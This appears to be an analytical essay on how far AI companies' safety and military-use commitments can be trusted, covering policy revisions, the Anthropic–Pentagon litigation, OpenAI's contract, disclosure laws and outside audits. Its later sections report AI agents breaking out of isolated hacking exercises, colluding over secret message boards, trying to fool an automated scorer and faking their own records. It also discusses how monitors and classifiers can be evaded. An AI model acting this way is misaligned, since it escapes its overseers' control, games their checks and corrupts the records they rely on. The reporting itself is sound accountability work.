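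When a policy names who is in charge of it, outsiders know whom to hold responsible. Google's 2018 principles page named nobody, while Anthropic's first policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to report to the board every quarter and list any deficiencies. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, this officer also interprets the rules, approves decisions to release models and proposes changes to the policy, so the person who would spot a breach can also suggest changing what counts as one.

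None of the three promises required advance notice of changes. In 2023 Anthropic promised to record any update in the document before putting it into effect, but the 2026 version allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect, as it did with the 2026 version itself. Advance notice keeps a promise in force for a while after the company has decided to drop it. If Google had announced in August 2024 that its weapons exclusion would end in February 2025, employees could have objected and customers could have left while it still applied.

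For a promise to be credible, breaking it also has to bring a penalty, and Google's employees imposed one in 2018. Anthropic's penalty was damage to its reputation, and some observers now say that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. This kind of damage also affects companies that kept their promises, which weakens the incentive to keep them.

### Scoring the companies

The most thorough check of a whole set of promises covers the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered these for each of the 16 signatories using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers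 separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would want. Eleven of them scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, and the individual scores they describe fit the lower figure.)

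These percentages measure disclosure. A company gets no points for guarding its model weights well if it doesn't disclose how, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of a company's security could weaken it. Other scores overstate what companies do. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, often because they have no models that generate them. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

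The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also promotes their products, and none met the standard for helping citizens understand AI. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. That is what one would expect if signing committed companies to little, since signing is easiest for a company that already planned to do what it promised.

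The study is also limited as evidence about restraint, because all eight commitments are promises to do something a company can document, such as test models or share information. Nobody could have scored Google's weapons exclusion, a promise not to do something, from Google's own documents.

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state what evidence would show it has been met, and that signatories report on their progress, for instance after six months. MIT Technology Review had earlier checked by asking the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. The magazine found signs of progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information.

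### Does corporate structure make promises harder to drop?

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, so a customer or a citizen worried about surveillance has no standing.

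Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The Trust is a weaker check on changes to the policy than that power suggests, because it has no vote on them. In both the 2023 and July 2026 versions, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment while the Trust was in place. Perhaps the trustees agreed with the change, but outsiders cannot tell from the policy.

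The 2026 policy gives the Trust more power over individual decisions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model mainly by arguing that other developers pose the same risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. But the board could remove these powers by the same procedure it used to remove the pause, and the Trust's remedy would then be to replace directors.

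OpenAI's arrangement involves people outside the company. When it restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the operating company's directors, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the plan. On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance, a kind of notice that none of the published principles provided.

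A promise to a state attorney general is more credible than one to the public, because the office can investigate and go to court. But the conditions OpenAI accepted cover who governs the company and how it handles safety, and largely leave its usage policies and Model Spec up to the company. OpenAI signed the classified Pentagon deal four months after accepting them. Its mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, is also broad enough that a director could sincerely believe military work serves it.

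### The companies' reply

Companies say that rules for AI have to change because AI does, which is partly right. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chat programs, and the strictest security standard that experts had defined turned out to be "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that the company quotes. Williams and Freund think that openly dropping the promise to pause was better than either pausing, which Anthropic thought would let less careful developers take the lead, or keeping the promise on paper while using the exception in the footnote. They were rather negative about the decision at first, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

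The first policy also seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says the policy led it to build filters against requests for help with biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require something like them. This is the company's own account of how the policy worked, so a skeptic has reason to discount it somewhat. But it fits the rest of the record, since Anthropic kept the parts it could meet at what it called "reasonable costs" and dropped the part that might have made it lose its position.

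Public revisions are also evidence, though stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, marks what it altered in recent changes, and lists its reasons. Readers can see from these records that in July 2026 it stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff an unredacted copy of its risk reports, and now guarantees one to at least 200 employees. It had previously presented the wider circulation as a safeguard against excessive redaction. Google's critics had to find its change in the Internet Archive. Someone who distrusts both companies can learn more from Anthropic's revisions, including the unflattering ones, than from Google's.

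Publishing a policy change does not help people who relied on the old promise if they learn of the change on the day it takes effect. A notice period would help them, and the company could still change its rules. The company could promise notice only for changes that loosen a limit, and make clarifications and additions at once. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and most of the changes were clarifications or additions, so waiting six months for each version would have been unreasonable.

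## Can a contract or a deployment design limit what a military does with a model?

A contractual limit should be more durable than a company's own principles, because the company can rewrite its principles at any time but needs the other party's agreement to change a contract. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of this so far, because it went to court and both sides had to state on the record what the limits were and who could enforce them.

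### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin described what followed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic set looser rules for national-security users than for commercial customers, and by January 2026 the national-security users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

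That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's contracts to buy AI services, so the demand now also applies to Anthropic's competitors.

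On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that his other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential.

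Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

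### What Anthropic could see and enforce

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her most useful finding for a skeptic is that the two bans are "a purely contractual limit". That confirms what Anthropic said in its April court filing, that it cannot see or stop what the Pentagon does with Claude. Anthropic had a reason to play down its powers, since it was accused of being able to sabotage military systems, but the government had good reason to contest the claim and offered nothing to contradict it.

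Anthropic's role ends when it delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it can change the model only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before use. The commercial Claude has filters that can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. Claude Gov, the national-security version, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

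Anthropic could still ask someone who could see how the military used its model, and one of its executives apparently did so after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to press reports in the court record, the company raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, a defence software contractor. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Lin could not tell from the record what had worried the executive. Michael nevertheless listed the episode among his reasons for treating the company as a threat, which may lead other suppliers to conclude that it is safer not to ask.

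The Pentagon also distrusted Anthropic. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden "backdoors". The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a future version. Lin noted that the government had not explained why testing each version beforehand would be insufficient. One possible reason is that a model could pass the tests and still misbehave in a rare situation that nobody had tried. Still, the Pentagon could test the model, while Anthropic had no way to check how the Pentagon was using it.

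### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The older law lets the department exclude a supplier when "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

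The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under it. On September 25 a panel of that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from doing something, and that the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. (Lin's order describes one such refusal. It happened at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix it.)

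Anthropic's good intentions did not help it in the D.C. Circuit, because the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this passage and the majority's answer to the point that Anthropic has no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot make do with models "trapped in amber".

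The two courts agree more on the technical facts than their rulings suggest. Anthropic cannot change a model it has already delivered, but it decides what the next one will be like. Training is therefore the only kind of limit Anthropic could impose without the Pentagon's cooperation, and the company already trains Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons. Training would work less well against surveillance, because a request to summarise someone's travel records looks much the same whether the person is a foreign spy or a local journalist.

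The courts disagree about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the part of Katsas's opinion noting that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon moved only when negotiations broke down. Lin observed that the two bans had also caused no trouble for two years, that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and that Michael's memo complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". If she is right, a company that wants to keep a limit would do better to argue for it privately, but the public would then be less likely to hear that the limit was under pressure. The majority rejected Lin's explanation, but Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may have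 the same effect by making contractors more careful about publicising disputes.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that the verbs around "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", limit it to subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. The passages that Bot Mutiny quotes contradict this, and so does Reason's account, which says she did not reach the free-speech claim because she found that the law did not authorise the designation.

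On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors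 assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's strongest argument is about reliability in wartime. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. An officer under attack cannot wait for the company's answer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government on appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

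Amodei did not dispute that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the ban on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for them and that a mistake could be grave. For the surveillance ban, his argument was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

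A supplier that declines to sell for certain uses has little veto power if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he could. The government's case is stronger once contractors have built Claude into their systems, because removing it takes time (the Pentagon allowed 180 days). The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy from a company whose limits it cannot accept. It is a weaker reason to bar other contractors from using that company's products, especially since the government kept discussing the use of Anthropic's next model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos in spring 2026.

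A contract clause can constrain a military even if the company cannot police it, because the buyer's own lawyers have to advise on whether a planned use would breach it, and contractors do not want to be sued. The Pentagon fought hard over a clause that Anthropic could not police and was willing to give up a model it praised, which suggests that it thought the clause would make a difference, though Hegseth may have objected on principle to a company setting terms for the military.

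### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI says that its agreement is stronger because other developers removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's finding largely supports this claim for Anthropic. Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". Each company has an interest in belittling the other's contract, so the published clauses are a better guide than what either company says.

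The contract begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is in effect the wording Anthropic refused. The rest of the contract qualifies that permission.

OpenAI's red line on weapons is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract provides only that the system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause forbids nothing where none of these requires it, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The contract narrows OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, in the same way, covering only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same rules.

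OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published excerpt, the only rule with a date that would fix its version is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 25, 2023, which the contract cites for testing requirements. The years in the surveillance laws, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, are part of their names, and Congress has amended that act many times. The full contract may contain a clause that fixes the version of every law and policy it cites, but OpenAI has not published one.

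OpenAI also relies on cloud-only deployment, which rules out some weapons, such as a drone that needs a model on board to keep hunting after the enemy jams its radio. But software in a data centre could still choose a target from satellite images and send the coordinates to a missile battery, and a delay of a few seconds would not matter. Running in the cloud also does not by itself let the developer see how the model is used. That depends on who runs the software around the model. Claude reached the Pentagon through cloud providers too, and Anthropic could not read any prompts.

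OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden uses. This is an advantage over Claude Gov's monitor. But suppose Pentagon staff send a million requests a week, 100 of which breach a red line, and the classifiers catch 90% of the breaches and wrongly flag 1% of everything else. They would flag about 10,100 requests a week, of which 90, or about one in 112, would be real breaches. Someone with a security clearance would have to sort through all the flagged requests. An analyst could also split a surveillance project into many small requests, none of which looks suspicious.

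That person may be one of OpenAI's cleared staff, whom the company describes as "in the loop". Engineers working beside military users would be better placed than any filter to detect the purpose of a request. But if they saw a breach, the details would probably be classified, so they could report it to an inspector general or to Congress but not to the press, and perhaps not to colleagues without a clearance. They would also have no say in military policy. Techdirt quotes a transcript, reviewed by CNBC, in which Altman told staff, referring to the Iran strikes and the Venezuela operation, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

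The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could allow monitoring under some constraint. The additions of March 2 are better because they explicitly mention purchased data and prohibit deliberate tracking, but they still begin with "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the system without a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses OpenAI published includes this assurance, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it.

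The word "lawful" leaves the largest gap, because the government is the first to decide what it means and may do so in secret. A court that met in secret approved the NSA phone-records programme that Snowden exposed, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. For years before that ruling, an official who had promised to use AI only for lawful purposes could have run such a programme and believed they were keeping the promise.

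| Safeguard | What OpenAI can observe | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Where its models run | Nothing directly |
| Classifiers | Requests that its filters flag | Nothing, unless OpenAI reports it |
| Cleared staff | Projects they work on | Only what staff may lawfully disclose |
| Limits tied to law and policy | Public rules, plus whatever the Pentagon shares | Public rules, but not secret interpretations |
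| March 2 additions | Breaches that its filters or staff catch | The wording of two clauses |
| Termination | Whether it has grounds to leave | A public withdrawal |

If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI says that it could end the contract, "as with any contract". Citizens cannot do so because they are not parties to it. The Pentagon would lose one of several suppliers, a mild penalty unless OpenAI's models are well ahead of the rest. Ending the contract could have severe consequences for OpenAI. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

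The majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. Anthropic lost its case partly because it might shape a future version of Claude to deny the Pentagon some function. OpenAI already runs filters that could do this, and it can update them when it chooses. If Claude is a risk under the 2018 law, OpenAI's safeguards look like a more obvious one. The defence secretary would still have to decide that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and nothing suggests that he wants to. But OpenAI can enforce its limits only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it, and more effective filters would strengthen the legal case for excluding them. The appeals court could remove this problem by adopting Henderson's reading.

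### What Anthropic's losses show

Hegseth's penalties made Anthropic's stand a costly signal, though he dismissed it as "corporate virtue-signaling". Amodei knew about the penalties in advance, because Hegseth had named them two days before the refusal.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50–100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic made the estimate while asking a court for help, so it had a reason to overstate the losses, and Lin's rulings blocked the broadest measures. When the appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, it called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to a single company. Anthropic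 may also have hoped to win in court or to strike a late deal, and Michael's email of March 4 suggests a deal was possible. It may have gained goodwill among customers and recruits too.

Even with these reservations, the refusal gives Americans who worry that Anthropic would sell the Pentagon a tool for watching them fairly good evidence that it would not. A company willing to sell one would have signed. The refusal is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, since Amodei's objection was based on what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". He could drop the ban when the technology improves without contradicting himself. The refusal is also little evidence that Anthropic will keep its other promises, since the company dropped its promise to pause on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum.

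People outside the United States learn less. The surveillance ban protects only Americans, and Anthropic's rules allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence. A rival state would learn almost nothing about American restraint, because the Pentagon replaced the supplier and kept its freedom to act. The rival could even see a costly signal that the Pentagon won't restrain itself, since it gave up a model it valued rather than accept a limit on autonomous warfare. That reading may be too harsh, as a government with no plans for such weapons could still object to a company forbidding them. OpenAI says that in its own talks the department called mass domestic surveillance illegal and said it was not planning any.

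Anthropic's competitors have seen that insisting on limits can hurt a company. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. If that uncertainty persists, some companies that would otherwise have insisted on limits will give them up. A company's acceptance of "all lawful uses" would then be weaker evidence that it has no objection to surveillance.

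## What can transparency reports and outside audits establish?

Even with contracts, citizens must rely on what a company and the Pentagon choose to tell them. They rely on it less when an outsider examines the evidence, but how much less depends largely on who decides what the outsider sees.

In a transparency report, the state or company decides what to show. In the AI industry, this is usually a system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. In an evaluation, an outsider tests the model. In September 2026, METR, an American non-profit, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether it was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access and set the model five tasks (METR 2026). It did not try to verify that Anthropic had followed its own policies, and Anthropic could edit the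 text before publication. Evaluations like this are little help in checking promises of restraint, since testing a model does not show how anyone uses it.

In an audit, an outsider checks the actor's claims against its records. METR came close to this in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. With access to unpublished material, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. A reader with only Anthropic's summary would probably have missed the miscount.

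### What companies disclose about themselves

Even a company that wants to be candid can get its own report wrong. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

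Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. METR had not yet published anything about the incidents, so the prospect of an outsider reading the files was enough to bring the fourth incident to light.

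Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing what it pays the people who label its data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

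| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports, researchers prepared six |

The fall in scores does not prove that companies became more secretive, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. The jump in 2024 is also ambiguous, because companies began filling in the answers themselves that year. Anthropic was among the six companies that did not submit a report in 2025, which may have lowered its score.

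The index is more useful for showing where companies are most opaque. Wan and colleagues name training data, computing power, and what happens to models after release, including how people use them. Someone who doubts that limits on AI use are being kept would most want to know about usage. A high score shows only that a company published answers, and a company could earn points with convincing lies.

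### When a false report carries a penalty

Disclosure laws try to deter AI companies from lying in their reports. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has been in force since January 2026 and is the first American state law aimed at the largest AI developers. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, though the law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as this report. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether they follow their own framework.

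Under SB 53, the California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whether the company lied, failed to publish a required document or broke its own framework. The law therefore gives some legal force to documents that companies used to rewrite at will. A company can still change its framework, but it must legally follow the current version until it does.

The penalty is small, though. If a company has a 20% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $200,000 to it. Even for the smallest company that the strictest rules cover, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The embarrassment of losing such a case might hurt more. Late in the process, legislators cut the cap from $10 million and exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments.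 The exemption protects honest companies, which make mistakes and might otherwise publish less, but it also gives dishonest ones a possible defense in court.

SB 53 would do little for citizens who fear surveillance. The law does not count surveillance as a catastrophic risk, and the California Assembly's summary lists lawful federal activity among the exemptions. A company could mislead the public about what the Pentagon does with its model without breaching SB 53, though consumer-protection law might still apply. Companies may also redact trade secrets and information that bears on security if they keep the full text for five years. They send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

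The European Union's AI Act has larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before release, and usually have to bring in independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

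Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion the maximum is €300 million, so a 20% chance of being caught would deter lies worth up to €60 million to it, if the Commission were willing to impose the full fine. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

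Both laws send much of the most revealing information to officials rather than the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, argues that private disclosure cannot create public trust by itself. A confidential report still gives some assurance to a citizen who trusts the regulator, because the company risks a fine if it lies, but a rival state has no reason to trust the regulator either.

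### What government agencies list

US agencies also report on their own AI. An executive order of December 2020 required civilian agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. They show, for example, that the Department of Homeland Security matches travellers' faces at airports and borders. Most governments disclose less about their use of AI.

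The White House's April 2025 rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the AI inventory, and they do not cover AI in national-security systems at any agency. Skeptics worry most about surveillance and autonomous weapons in these areas. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 civilian inventories it checked in 2023.

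An inventory is therefore good evidence that an agency uses the systems listed, since it has little reason to invent one, but poor evidence that it uses no others. Citizens could learn more from inventories if agencies also published how many uses they had withheld, by agency and legal ground. An enemy would learn little from these counts, and a sudden rise in them would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

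### METR's six days at OpenAI

The fullest public example of outsiders checking an AI company's records followed a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. The two organisations published 91 pages on August 26, the day OpenAI released its own 37-page account, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes.

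The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, including what the agents did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as June 26 to July 13, saying that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found evidence to support that end date. But the agents had used secret message boards since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could not look into either, and they had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent a recurrence.

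Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300.

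They then checked whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their files had written well over 95% of the messages. If agents missing from the files had written a tenth of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including three or fewer of theirs. But this check works only for activity that leaves a trace on the board, and OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board.

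The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would behave differently in other circumstances. METR had written in July that a thorough investigation needs such tests, along with full transcripts, staff interviews and information about training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

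Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and its readings tended to favor the attackers. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked small parts of their own record as experiments, so auditors have to consider tampering by the agents as well as by the company.

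Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. These findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which counts in favour of the investigators' honesty. The investigators could not confirm OpenAI's account of how its safeguards failed, because they did not see that report before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate its key findings, so for those findings a reader has to trust advisers that OpenAI chose.

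### Who pays, and who can cut the text

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to tell readers whether the cuts mattered to its conclusions. METR noted one cut, a passage about how the main model was trained. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had used more than 100.

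METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Some readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong thought this disqualified the report. One wrote that nobody should call it independent when OpenAI could edit it and refuse METR access next time, and suggested that the law should force companies to accept something like air-crash investigators after serious incidents. Another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version.

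The same argument is under way about Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators such as METR access like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force many METR staff to step aside.

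Funding seems a smaller worry for evaluators than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, which rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could do without any one company's goodwill, but it would have nothing to examine if they all denied it access. Experience in the field can also lead to conflicts of interest. Klyman, who helped lead the 2025 transparency index, joined Google that October, after the scores were final, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

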